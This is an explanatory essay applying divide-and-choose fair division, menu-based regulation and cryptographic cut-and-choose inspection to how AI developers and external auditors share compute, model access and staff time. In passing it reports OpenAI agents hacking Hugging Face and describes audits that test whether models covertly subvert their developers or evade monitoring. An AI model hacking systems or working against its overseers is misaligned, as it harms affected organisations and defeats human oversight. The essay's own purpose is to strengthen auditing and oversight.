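# Divide and choose for sharing compute and evaluation budgets between an AI developer and an external auditor

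## What an AI developer and an outside auditor would be dividing

Divide and choose, also called cut and choose, is a procedure for sharing something between two parties. One party splits it into two piles, and the other takes whichever pile it prefers. Most people learn it as children, when sharing cake. The procedure belongs to the theory of fair division, a field of mathematics and economics that studies how to share goods among people who value them differently. It works without a judge, even if the two parties disagree about what things are worth.

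An AI developer about to release a new model wants computing power, time with the finished model and the attention of its engineers. An external auditor, meaning an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or safety practices, wants the same things. At present the developer mostly decides how much of each the auditor gets. With divide and choose, each could secure a minimum share, but only under certain assumptions about the goods, each party's right to them and, above all, what each side knows of the other's values. It is far from obvious that an AI audit meets these assumptions.

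### What auditors do and what they use up

Much of the public record concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR's *Updates* lists its publications, which cover several kinds of work. In June and September 2026 it published summaries of the tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It has also reviewed parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In each of two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems the developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. For a broader study, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, METR sent two staff members and a contractor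 to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of how the agents had behaved.

Those were visits, but developers have begun to plan for longer stays since September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who observe models during training and question staff directly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives the clearest account of what they would do there. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests bring out no tendency to do so, the model never tried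 to do so during use inside the company, and someone would notice if it reasoned its way toward subversion. To check these claims, an auditor needs training records for the first, a great deal of computing for the second, and logs of the model's internal use for the third.

Compute is the easiest of these to price. Auditors mostly use it as inference credits, which buy answers from a model running on the developer's machines. Developers measure this use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an auditor with many tests to run, credits alone are not enough, because the developer also has to keep enough chips free to serve the requests.

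METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026, for projects that include risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. But it does not pay for all of its computing, and acknowledges that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Some tests also need accelerator-hours (one accelerator-hour is one hour on one AI chip). An auditor needs these to alter a model rather than just question it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, let an auditor look for when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. After the Hugging Face incident, The Decoder reported, METR argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models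 involved and analyse the training data.

The developer and the auditor would also be dividing the time of the developer's staff, because the people best able to answer an auditor's questions are usually the ones building the next model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that handing an auditor a million documents has the same effect as handing over none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report supports his point, since it relied on interviews with key employees and written answers to METR's questions as well as internal materials.

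Not all of these resources need to be divided. The auditor and the developer can both read a transcript (the record of what a model wrote and did) without using it up, though sharing one puts the developer's secrecy at risk. Chip time and engineers' time do need to be divided, because the developer loses any hour that goes to the auditor. The days before a release can be partly shared. Both sides could in principle use the model in the same week, but the auditor wants a fixed version to test while the developer wants to keep changing it, and both draw on the capacity the company has set aside for a model that is not yet on sale.

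The developer has many other uses for the compute an auditor would receive. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute use, and give two made-up examples. In one, research on new capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute. In the other, from a company that has agreed to slow down, that research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Their categories also include the company's own monitoring of its models. Compute given to the auditor may therefore come from research or serving customers, but it may also come from the developer's own safety work, so giving the auditor more does not necessarily make the model safer.

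Nobody can say with much precision how large a budget an audit needs. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" had run ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Without them, there is no standard test suite whose running costs could be used to set an auditor's budget, so the developer and auditor have to negotiate it.

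### Who sets the budget now

Neither law nor voluntary pledges fix the amounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge whether it gave them a large budget or a small one.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what counts as appropriate, and that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. They propose describing these three aspects of access separately. This is useful for dividing a budget because a developer can be generous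 with one and restrictive with another. For example, six weeks with a model is of little use to an auditor who can send it only a few questions a day.

An auditor may also get no access at all. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

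Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving an outside auditor access. In October it began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the arrangement, says the team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues in risk, and compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto what it publishes, but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

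Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is also paying Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them.

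OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers and compute for its own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators.

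Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how such a budget works from day to day. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI. It can read their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the compute, supplies devices and desks, and approves each team member. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

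None of these arrangements uses divide and choose, judging by their published terms. The closest is METR's agreement with OpenAI, in which OpenAI selects the run, the two agree on resources, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. METR can decide how to spend a budget, but it doesn't choose between two budgets, and OpenAI doesn't have to accept the share METR leaves.

### The procedure and its terms

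To use divide and choose, the developer and the auditor first put compute, access and time into a shared pool. They then divide the pool in three steps.

1. The parties settle who is to be the divider and who the chooser.
2. The divider splits the whole pool into two piles.
3. The chooser takes the pile it prefers, and the divider keeps the other.

The divider and the chooser do not negotiate over the piles. The chooser takes one whole pile, and the divider cannot change the piles after seeing which one the chooser wants.

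To judge whether the result is fair, we need a measure of what a pile is worth to each party. A *valuation* is the number a party assigns to each possible pile. For an auditor, it might represent how much the pile would help it find out about the model, and for a developer, the revenue or research progress the pile makes possible. We can set each party's valuation of the whole pool at 100 points, so that 40 points means two fifths of everything at stake for that party. The developer's 40 points and the auditor's 40 points need not be the same amount of benefit, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to compare them.

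A valuation is *additive* if a pile is worth the sum of what its parts are worth separately. This is a strong condition because it rules out cases where the value of one resource depends on how much of another a party has. For example, inference credits are worth little to an auditor who has no days left to use them, and an additive valuation can't represent that.

A division is *proportional* if each of two equal parties gets at least half of the pool by its own valuation. It is *envy-free* if neither party would rather have the other's pile. The two conditions are equivalent for two parties with additive valuations, since a party that holds at least 50 of its 100 points must value the other pile at 50 or fewer. Without additivity, a division can meet one condition and fail the other, because proportionality compares a party's pile with the whole pool, while envy-freeness compares it with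 the other party's pile.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer and an auditor have two weeks before a model's release. They are dividing four resources, each of which can be split: the first week with the model, the second week, a stock of inference credits, and accelerator-hours for fine-tuning.

| Part of the pool (invented example) | Points to the developer | Points to the auditor |
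|---|---:|---:|
| First week with the model | 20 | 40 |
| Second week with the model | 40 | 15 |
| Inference credits | 10 | 35 |
| Accelerator-hours for fine-tuning | 30 | 10 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 100 |

In one possible explanation of the numbers, the auditor wants to start early so that it has time to follow up on worrying results. It also wants credits, since most of its tests consist of running the model repeatedly. The developer cares most about the second week, when it makes its final changes, and about chips for training. It places little value on credits because it already runs the model on its own machines.

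Both valuations are additive, and half of any part is worth half its points. For example, if the parties split the first week in half, each half is worth 10 points to the developer and 20 to the auditor.

Now suppose the auditor gets the first week and the credits, and the developer gets the second week and the accelerator-hours. The auditor values its own share at 40 + 35 = 75 points, and the developer values its own at 40 + 30 = 70. The division is proportional. It is also envy-free, because the auditor values the developer's share at only 25 points and the developer values the auditor's at only 30.

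Suppose the developer keeps both weeks and gives the auditor all the credits and all the accelerator-hours. The auditor values its own share at 35 + 10 = 45 points and the developer's at 55, while the developer values its own share at 60. The division is therefore neither proportional nor envy-free, although it might look generous because the auditor receives all the compute in the pool. Under divide and choose, the auditor would not have to accept it. As chooser, it could take the two weeks instead, and as divider, it could make two piles that it values at 50 points each and be content with either.

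## What divide and choose guarantees, and why

Settling a division by letting the other side choose is a very old idea. In USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 13*, the American Catholic bishops' edition, the herders of Abram (later Abraham) and his nephew Lot quarrel because the land cannot support both households. Abram proposes that they separate, and offers to go right if Lot goes left, or left if Lot goes right. Lot takes the well-watered Jordan Plain. Because Abram does not try to divide the land into two parts that he values equally, he has no assurance about what Lot will leave him.

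In the 1940s, the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster looked for a way to extend the two-party procedure to any number of people. Ianovski (2011), in *Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, quotes Steinhaus's 1948 statement that "the greed, the ignorance, and the envy" of the other partners cannot deprive anyone of the share due to them by their own estimate, by which Steinhaus meant a proportional share. LiCalzi and Nicolò (2005), in *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good*, trace the idea of an envy-free share to a 1958 book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern, and say it became widely known after a 1967 paper by the economist Duncan Foley.

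### The model and the proof

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, represents the thing to be shared as a line that the parties can cut anywhere. LiCalzi and Nicolò point out that several divisible goods can count as a single good whose parts differ, so the pool in an audit fits this model if we lay its parts end to end. As before, each party's valuation is additive and puts the whole pool at 100 points (Endriss uses 1). The model also assumes that no pile has negative value and that each valuation is continuous, which means that a pile's value doesn't jump as the pile grows.

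The two piles, A and B, are worth *d*(A) and *d*(B) to the divider and *c*(A) and *c*(B) to the chooser.

The chooser takes the pile it values more, or either one if *c*(A) = *c*(B). It never values the other pile more than its own, so it doesn't envy the divider. Because *c*(A) + *c*(B) = 100, the larger value is at least 50, so the chooser gets at least half the pool by its own valuation, however the divider splits it.

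The divider gets whichever pile the chooser leaves, so it has to protect itself by making two piles it values equally, with *d*(A) = *d*(B). Whichever pile the chooser takes, the divider then keeps one it values just as highly. Since *d*(A) + *d*(B) = 100, that pile is worth 50 to the divider.

An even split of this kind always exists because the divider's valuation is continuous. As a marker moves along the line from left to right, with everything behind it in pile A and everything ahead of it in pile B, the value of A to the divider goes from 0 to 100. The value never jumps, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal 50 at some point.

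Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, use the same argument for preferences that need not be additive. They assume that preferences are continuous and that a party always prefers a piece to any smaller piece inside it, so each party has exactly one halfway point on the line. The divider can therefore still make two piles that it likes equally, and neither party will envy the other. But if the divider's valuation isn't additive, the divider can no longer be sure that each pile is worth half of the whole.

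As Endriss explains, the rule is only that one party makes two piles and the other takes one. Dividing evenly and taking the better pile are advice on how to play. Nobody can enforce even division, since only the divider knows what the piles are worth to it. The chooser doesn't need to enforce it, because it can get at least half by its own valuation however the piles are made. The divider is guaranteed half only if it divides evenly by its own valuation. If it makes piles that it values at 70 and 30, it may end up with the 30. A divider that knows the chooser's values can sometimes get more than half from an uneven split, but then it is relying on that knowledge and not on the guarantee.

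### Why half the pool means no envy

For two parties with additive valuations, a division of the whole pool is envy-free exactly when it is proportional. A party that values its own pile at *x* points values the other at 100 − *x*, so it has no envy exactly when *x* is at least 50, which is also the condition for proportionality.

The result depends on the parties dividing everything. Ianovski notes that people who throw the cake away have no reason to envy each other. A developer and an auditor would also have no reason for envy if the developer cancelled the audit and discarded the compute.

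It also depends on there being only two parties. In one of Ianovski's examples, three people share a cake. One cares only about the first tenth and gets it. The other two care only about the last six tenths, of which one gets two thirds and the other gets one third. Each person has at least a third of the cake by their own valuation, but of the other two, the one with the smaller piece envies the one with the larger. A developer sharing a pool with two auditors could face the same problem.

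Additivity matters too. An auditor that needs credits and time together might value the whole pool at 100 points but each of two piles at only 30. Whichever pile it received, it would not envy the developer, but it would have less than half of the pool's value. If either pile would instead let the auditor run most of the same tests, it might value one at 60 and the other at 80. With the first pile, it would have more than half of the pool's value and still envy the developer.

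### What each side has to know

Neither party needs to know the other's values to follow its strategy. Ianovski describes a standard model in which a procedure can use only two kinds of question: what a given piece is worth to a party, and where that party would cut to make a piece of a given value. Divide and choose needs one question of each kind. The divider says where its halfway point is, and the chooser says whether one of the piles is worth at least half to it. A developer could therefore take part even if it refused to disclose what a week's work on an unreleased model is worth.

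The guarantee also holds if the other party behaves badly. A divider that has made an even split loses nothing if the chooser takes the pile it values less, whether by mistake or out of spite, and the chooser can still take the better pile if the divider makes an absurd split. The mathematician Gale (1993) remarked that anyone who feels cheated has only himself to blame.

This makes the procedure attractive for an audit, where the two organisations may not trust each other and have good reason to keep their plans private. It guarantees each party half of the pool by that party's own valuation, but this may be more or less than a good audit requires.

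### Working through the example

In the invented example, the developer values the first week at 20 points, the second week at 40, the credits at 10 and the accelerator-hours at 30. The auditor values them at 40, 15, 35 and 10. If the developer divides, it can put the second week and one third of the accelerator-hours in pile A, and everything else in pile B. To the developer, pile A is worth 40 + 10 = 50 points, and pile B is worth 20 + 10 + 20 = 50. To the auditor, pile A is worth 15 + 3.3 = 18.3 points, and pile B is worth 40 + 35 + 6.7 = 81.7. The auditor takes pile B. Each party then has at least half the points by its own valuation, and neither would swap.

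The developer could also divide evenly by putting the second week with the credits (40 + 10) and the first week with the accelerator-hours (20 + 30). The auditor values these piles at 15 + 35 = 50 and 40 + 10 = 50, so it doesn't care which one it takes, and both sides end up with exactly 50.

The developer could also lay the parts in a line and cut at the point where it values both sides equally, as in the proof. If the order is first week, second week, credits, accelerator-hours, the developer's running total reaches 50 points three quarters of the way through the second week, so it cuts there. The auditor values the part before the cut at 40 + 11.25 = 51.25 points and takes it.

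When the auditor divides, the developer can get the advantage instead. The auditor could put the first week and two sevenths of the credits in one pile, which it values at 50 points (40 + 10), and everything else in the other, which it also values at 50 (15 + 25 + 10). The developer values the first pile at 22.9 points and the second at 77.1, so it takes the second.

| Divider (invented example) | One pile | The other pile | Developer gets | Auditor gets |
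|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Developer | Second week, one third of accelerator-hours | First week, credits, two thirds of accelerator-hours | 50 | 81.7 |
| Developer | Second week, credits | First week, accelerator-hours | 50 | 50 |
| Developer | First week, three quarters of second week | One quarter of second week, credits, accelerator-hours | 50 | 51.25 |
| Auditor | First week, two sevenths of credits | Second week, five sevenths of credits, accelerator-hours | 77.1 | 50 |

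When the developer divides evenly, it gets 50 points whichever even split it picks, but the auditor gets between 50 and 82.5 points depending on the split. A developer that knows nothing about the auditor's values cannot tell which even splits would give the auditor more.

An even split like this one, in which each pile is worth exactly 50 points to both sides, exists for any two parties with valuations of this kind. LiCalzi and Nicolò cite a 1961 theorem by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier that implies this. The chooser can therefore hope for more than 50 points but can't count on it.

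### What the procedure does not promise

A division is *equitable* if both parties get the same fraction of the total, each by its own valuation. Divide and choose doesn't ensure this, as the result of 50 for the developer and 81.7 for the auditor shows. The imbalance tends to favour the chooser. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007), in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake - Revisited*, observe that a divider who doesn't know the chooser's preferences is limited to exactly half, while the chooser can generally get more. How much this matters is debatable, because the two percentages are based on different valuations. LiCalzi and Nicolò call the assumption behind comparing them demanding.

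The failure of efficiency is harder to dismiss. A division is *Pareto efficient* if no other split is better for one party and no worse for the other. The split that gives each side 50 points is far from efficient. As the earlier calculation showed, if the auditor took the first week and the credits and the developer took the rest, the auditor would get 75 points and the developer 70. Yet the procedure can leave them with 50 each even if neither makes a mistake.

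Even the split that gives the auditor 81.7 points is slightly wasteful. The auditor holds two thirds of the accelerator-hours, a share worth 6.7 points to it and 20 to the developer. If it traded that share for half of the second week, the developer would still have 50 points and the auditor would have 82.5.

*Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division* (Hill and Morrison, 2009) gives a starker example. One person values only the top half of a square cake, and the other values only the bottom half. If the divider cuts vertically down the middle, each gets half of what they care about. A horizontal cut through the middle could give both everything they want.

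Brams and colleagues nevertheless describe the procedure as efficient. Part of the disagreement is over which alternatives to compare it with. Endriss agrees that it is efficient among divisions that use a single cut, provided both parties place some value on every slice. Hill and Morrison show that this condition matters with an example in which the divider values a cake evenly along its length and the chooser wants only the first and last quarters. The divider cuts in the middle, and each party gets half the cake's value by their own valuation. A cut at the first quarter would still give the chooser half, but would give the divider three quarters.

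There is little reason to consider only single cuts when dividing an audit budget, because its parts, such as inference credits and accelerator-hours, have no natural order from left to right as a cake does. The parties can put any part in either pile, which often allows much better divisions. According to Nautilus' *All is not fair in cake cutting and math*, there is always a division between two people that is envy-free, equitable and efficient. But a divider who doesn't know what the chooser wants can't find that division. Some other procedures aim for such results by collecting more information from both sides.

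Collecting more information gives the parties more opportunities to lie. Bhattacharya and Khare looked for rules that are envy-free, efficient among divisions with one cut, and *strategy-proof*, meaning that no party can gain by misstating its preferences. They proved that such a rule exists only if the parties' possible halfway points take at most two values. If there are exactly two, the only such rules are the two versions of divide and choose, one with each party as the divider.

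A third value causes trouble because it can let the divider gain by lying about its halfway point. For example, the divider's halfway point might be 40% of the way along the line, while the chooser's is at 60%. If the divider is honest, it cuts at 40%, the chooser takes the right-hand piece, and the divider keeps the first 40%. If 50% is also a believable halfway point, the divider can claim it and cut there. The chooser still prefers the right-hand piece, so the divider keeps the first 50%.

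Allowing more cuts doesn't remove the difficulty. Bhattacharya and Khare cite a 2023 result by Xiaolin Bu, Jiaxin Song and Biaoshuai Tao for two parties who, as in the invented example, place some value on every part of the pool and value each part evenly throughout. It shows that no rule without randomness can both guarantee each party a proportional share and make honesty always the best policy. Divide and choose guarantees the proportional share but is only what Ianovski calls "weakly truthful", meaning that an honest party is always safe but a dishonest one may sometimes do better.

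### What the proof assumes

The guarantee of half the pool without envy depends on six assumptions, and an AI audit puts pressure on all of them.

1. The parties can divide the pool as finely as they like. Otherwise the divider may have no even split to offer. In the example, the developer happens to have one made of whole parts. If it valued the second week at 60 points and everything else at 40, it would have to split that week.
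2. Both valuations are additive. Without this, the parties can still avoid envy, but a pile that is as good as the other may be worth less than half of the whole.
3. The parties have equal entitlements, meaning that each has a right to the same fraction of the pool. Ianovski describes the cake as a windfall to which nobody has an exclusive right. An AI developer has paid for its chips and may think that an auditor is entitled to far less than half.
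4. Each party knows what the piles are worth to itself. A developer that misjudges its own needs can make piles that are even only on paper, and an auditor that has not yet seen the model has to guess which tests will turn out to matter.
5. Neither party has an interest in what the other receives. Endriss calls this the assumption of "no externalities". It fails if the developer expects the auditor to find something that would delay the release, because the developer then has a reason to want the auditor's pile to be less useful.
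6. The pool is fixed, and each party receives its pile as described. Half of a small pool is a small share, so a developer that withholds resources before the division can weaken the audit without breaking the rule. Credits are also worth less than they appeared to be if the developer has no chips free to serve the auditor's requests.

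## Dividing a budget compared with offering a menu or choosing what to inspect

In divide and choose, the divider has a reason to make the piles even because it keeps whatever the chooser leaves. People also use "cut and choose" for two other arrangements, neither of which divides a resource this way. In a menu, one side lists options and the other picks one. In an inspection, one side prepares many items that should all meet the same standard, and the other picks which to open.

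| Arrangement | What one side prepares | What the other side picks | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Two piles that make up the whole pool | A pile to keep | The divider keeps it |
| Menu | A list of options | One option to carry out | Nothing comes of it |
| Inspection | Many items of the same kind | Items to open and check | It goes into use unopened |

The security expert Bruce Schneier gives an example with no leftover pile in *Self-Enforcing Protocols*. When Greece taxed antiquities, the owner declared what an object was worth, and the government could either tax that amount or buy the object at that price. An owner who declared too little might have to sell the object for less than it was worth, and one who declared too much would overpay in tax. A rule like this can work without a leftover pile if the side that makes the offer bears its consequences. Seabed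 mining, by contrast, is a true division, because a company proposes two sites and keeps the one that the international authority leaves.

### Marwala's proposal

Tshilidzi Marwala's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, published by the United Nations University in March 2026, applies the cake-cutting rule to AI regulation. It addresses the problem that companies know more about their models than regulators do. The developer is the cutter. It must disclose where its training data came from and what biases, safety limitations and operational risks the model may have, and suggest how regulators should evaluate the model. The regulator then chooses the tests, the auditing procedures or the limits on deployment.

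Marwala argues that this makes it best for developers to provide accurate information from the start, because they know the regulator will pick the strictest or most revealing evaluation "among the available options".

A developer that wants a mild evaluation should offer the regulator only mild ones. The regulator will pick the strictest evaluation listed, so adding an option can never lead to a milder one. For example, if the developer lists two mild evaluations, the regulator will have to settle for the stricter of the two, but if the developer adds a strict one, the regulator will pick that. Someone cutting a cake can't limit the chooser in this way, because whatever they leave out of one piece ends up in the other.

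In the invented example, suppose the developer offers the auditor only the inference credits, which the auditor values at 35 points and the developer at 10. In a division, the auditor would instead take the other pile, both weeks and all the accelerator-hours, which it values at 65 points. The developer would be left with 10. In a menu, the auditor would have to accept the credits, and the developer would keep resources that it values at 90 points. The developer could keep 95 by offering only half the credits. If it also listed a package of the first week and all the credits, the auditor would pick that package, and the developer would keep 70.

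Economists have studied the same problem inside organisations. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) models an agent, such as a company division, proposing projects to a principal, such as headquarters. The agent knows which projects are available. It can hide some but can't invent any. It tends to propose its favourite and hide the others, even when one of those would be far better for the principal. If the principal had to choose something from the list, the agent would propose only its favourite and get it every time. A regulator that could pick only from the developer's list would be in the same position.

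Some developers would still propose strict tests, since a company that is confident in its model might want a result that outsiders will believe. But such a company would probably be candid under most rules, and Marwala's rule needs to work for companies that would otherwise be less candid.

### What would restore the incentive

The simplest remedy is to let the regulator add its own options. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving out a strict test the regulator already knew about. Marwala may have intended this, since the proposal also says regulators can "independently choose" tests based on what developers disclose.

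The EU AI Act's *Article 92* already gives the EU a power of this kind by letting the AI Office, part of the European Commission, conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and require developers to reduce risks. But a regulator can only add tests it thinks of, and the developer may be the only one who knows where the model is weak.

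Penalties for omissions would help with that. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines if they give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information. Wilson Sonsini reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A short list of suggested tests might not count as incomplete information, though. A rule requiring the developer to list every relevant test it had already run would be clearer, because investigators could later compare the list with the company's records.

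The penalty has to be larger when discovery is less likely. In the invented example, a developer that offers half the credits and hides the larger package keeps 95 points instead of 70, a gain of 25. Suppose there is a one in four chance that someone discovers the omission, but only after the release, when the developer has already benefited. The penalty would then have to exceed 100 points, the value of the whole pool, to outweigh the gain on average.

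Regulators can also reward disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which can give a company a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Some serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify.

Another remedy is to let the auditor reject the whole list. Guo and Shmaya find that the principal should always accept a project that is good enough for it and accept a worse one only some of the time. The more the agent stands to gain from the worse project, the lower its chance of acceptance should be. In the invented example, suppose the developer cannot release the model without an audit, and that a rejection leaves it with nothing. If the auditor accepts an offer of all the credits only 77% of the time, the developer can expect 0.77 × 90 = 69.3 points, less than the 70 it would get by offering the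 larger package. For an offer of half the credits, the auditor would have to lower the acceptance rate to 73%, since 0.73 × 95 = 69.4.

This requires the auditor to know roughly what each offer is worth to the developer, and sometimes to refuse an audit that would have been better than none. The threat also works only if refusal hurts the developer. Where audits are voluntary, a developer whose offer the auditor rejects can release the model anyway, and may be glad to have avoided the audit.

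If the regulator can block a release, however, the developer may offer a generous menu even without a rule about acceptance rates. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer that wants to move from the status quo, at 0, to its ideal, at 1. The other side can pick any point on the menu or veto them all, and the proposer doesn't know which point the other side would like best. If that point is more likely to lie near the status quo than far from it, the proposer does best to offer everything between 0 and 1. The other side then often gets exactly what it wants. When the proposer has more reason to think the two sides agree, it offers a smaller menu.

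For an AI model, 0 could stand for no release and 1 for a release without restrictions. A developer that didn't know how cautious the regulator was might then offer several kinds of restricted release. This supports Marwala's suggestion that developers propose operating limits and regulators choose among them. But the developer offers these options because it fears a veto. The result also doesn't cover hidden risks, because in the model of Kartik and colleagues the side with the veto knows how each option would affect it.

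The regulator could also write the whole menu itself. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, imagine a regulator that offers a set of licences and lets each AI provider pick one. Each licence caps the provider's price according to how its model performs in tests, and entering the market costs a fixed fee. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider whose model breaks the rules can't expect to earn back the fee with any of them, and so has no reason to enter, while a provider that complies can make a profit with at least one.

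Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. Checklists often violate this condition. Suppose a checklist requires an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of users. One model has an error rate of 18% for the first group and 0% for the second, and another has the reverse rates. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two models at random has an error rate of 9% for each group and passes. A regulator that writes the menu stops the developer from leaving out strict options, but may create loopholes.

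Marwala's proposal is more convincing on disclosure than on the choice of tests. A regulator with a detailed account of a model's training data and known weaknesses can devise tests it would otherwise have missed. If the account later proves false, the regulator has a written statement to use against the developer. Both benefits come from the duty to disclose and the penalties that enforce it, so the regulator would have them even if the developer never suggested a test.

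### Choosing what to inspect

Someone still has to check whether the disclosures are true. Cryptographers use a version of cut and choose for this kind of problem. *Cut-and-Choose Protocol* (Crépeau, 2011) defines it as a way for one party to convince another that it constructed some data honestly. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau took the name from the way two children split a piece of cake (*Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, 1988). The earliest cryptographic use they knew of was by Michael Rabin in 1977. The method never gives complete certainty, but Rabin called the remaining doubt "provably, negligibly small" in a discussion quoted in Chaum's *Demonstrating that a Public Predicate can be Satisfied Without Revealing Any Information*.

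In the version that Brassard and colleagues describe, a prover wants to show that it knows the solution to a puzzle without revealing it. In each round, the prover scrambles the puzzle and seals the result so that it can't make changes later. The verifier then asks it either to show that it scrambled the puzzle correctly or to show the solution in scrambled form. A prover that knows the solution can do either, and neither answer alone reveals the original solution. A prover that doesn't know the solution can prepare for only one of the two requests, so the verifier has at least a 50% chance of catching it in each round. Its chance of passing ten rounds is at most 1 in 1,024.

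*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) uses the technique to make digital coins. The customer wants coins that the bank can't trace, while the bank wants each coin to contain the customer's account number, hidden unless the customer spends the coin twice. The customer prepares a batch of sealed candidates. The bank picks half at random, has the customer open them and checks that they are correct. It then signs the unopened ones, which together make up the coin. The customer does keep what the bank leaves, but the bank has no use for the opened candidates after the check.

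An auditor could inspect a developer's training records in a similar way. Suppose the developer prepares *n* batches of records, of which *k* are bad, meaning that someone has altered them or removed something. The auditor opens *m* batches at random. If C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* batches from *n*, then C(*n* − *k*, *m*) of those choices contain no bad batch. The chance of missing every bad batch is therefore

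C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*).

If 4 of 20 batches are bad, an auditor that opens 5 at random has a C(16, 5) / C(20, 5) = 4,368 / 15,504 chance of missing all 4, or about 28%. If it opens 10, the chance falls to about 4%. If only one batch is bad, the auditor has a 75% chance of missing it when it opens 5 and a 50% chance when it opens 10.

| Batches opened, out of 20 | Chance of missing 1 bad batch | Chance of missing both of 2 | Chance of missing all of 4 |
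|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 10 | 50% | 24% | 4% |
| 15 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |

Even a fairly weak inspection can deter cheating if there is a penalty. Chaum and colleagues suggest that the bank could penalise customers enough to cancel their expected profit from one type of fraud. In the case with a 28% chance of escape, if a developer gained nothing when caught, a fine of more than about two fifths of the hoped-for gain would make cheating a loss on average.

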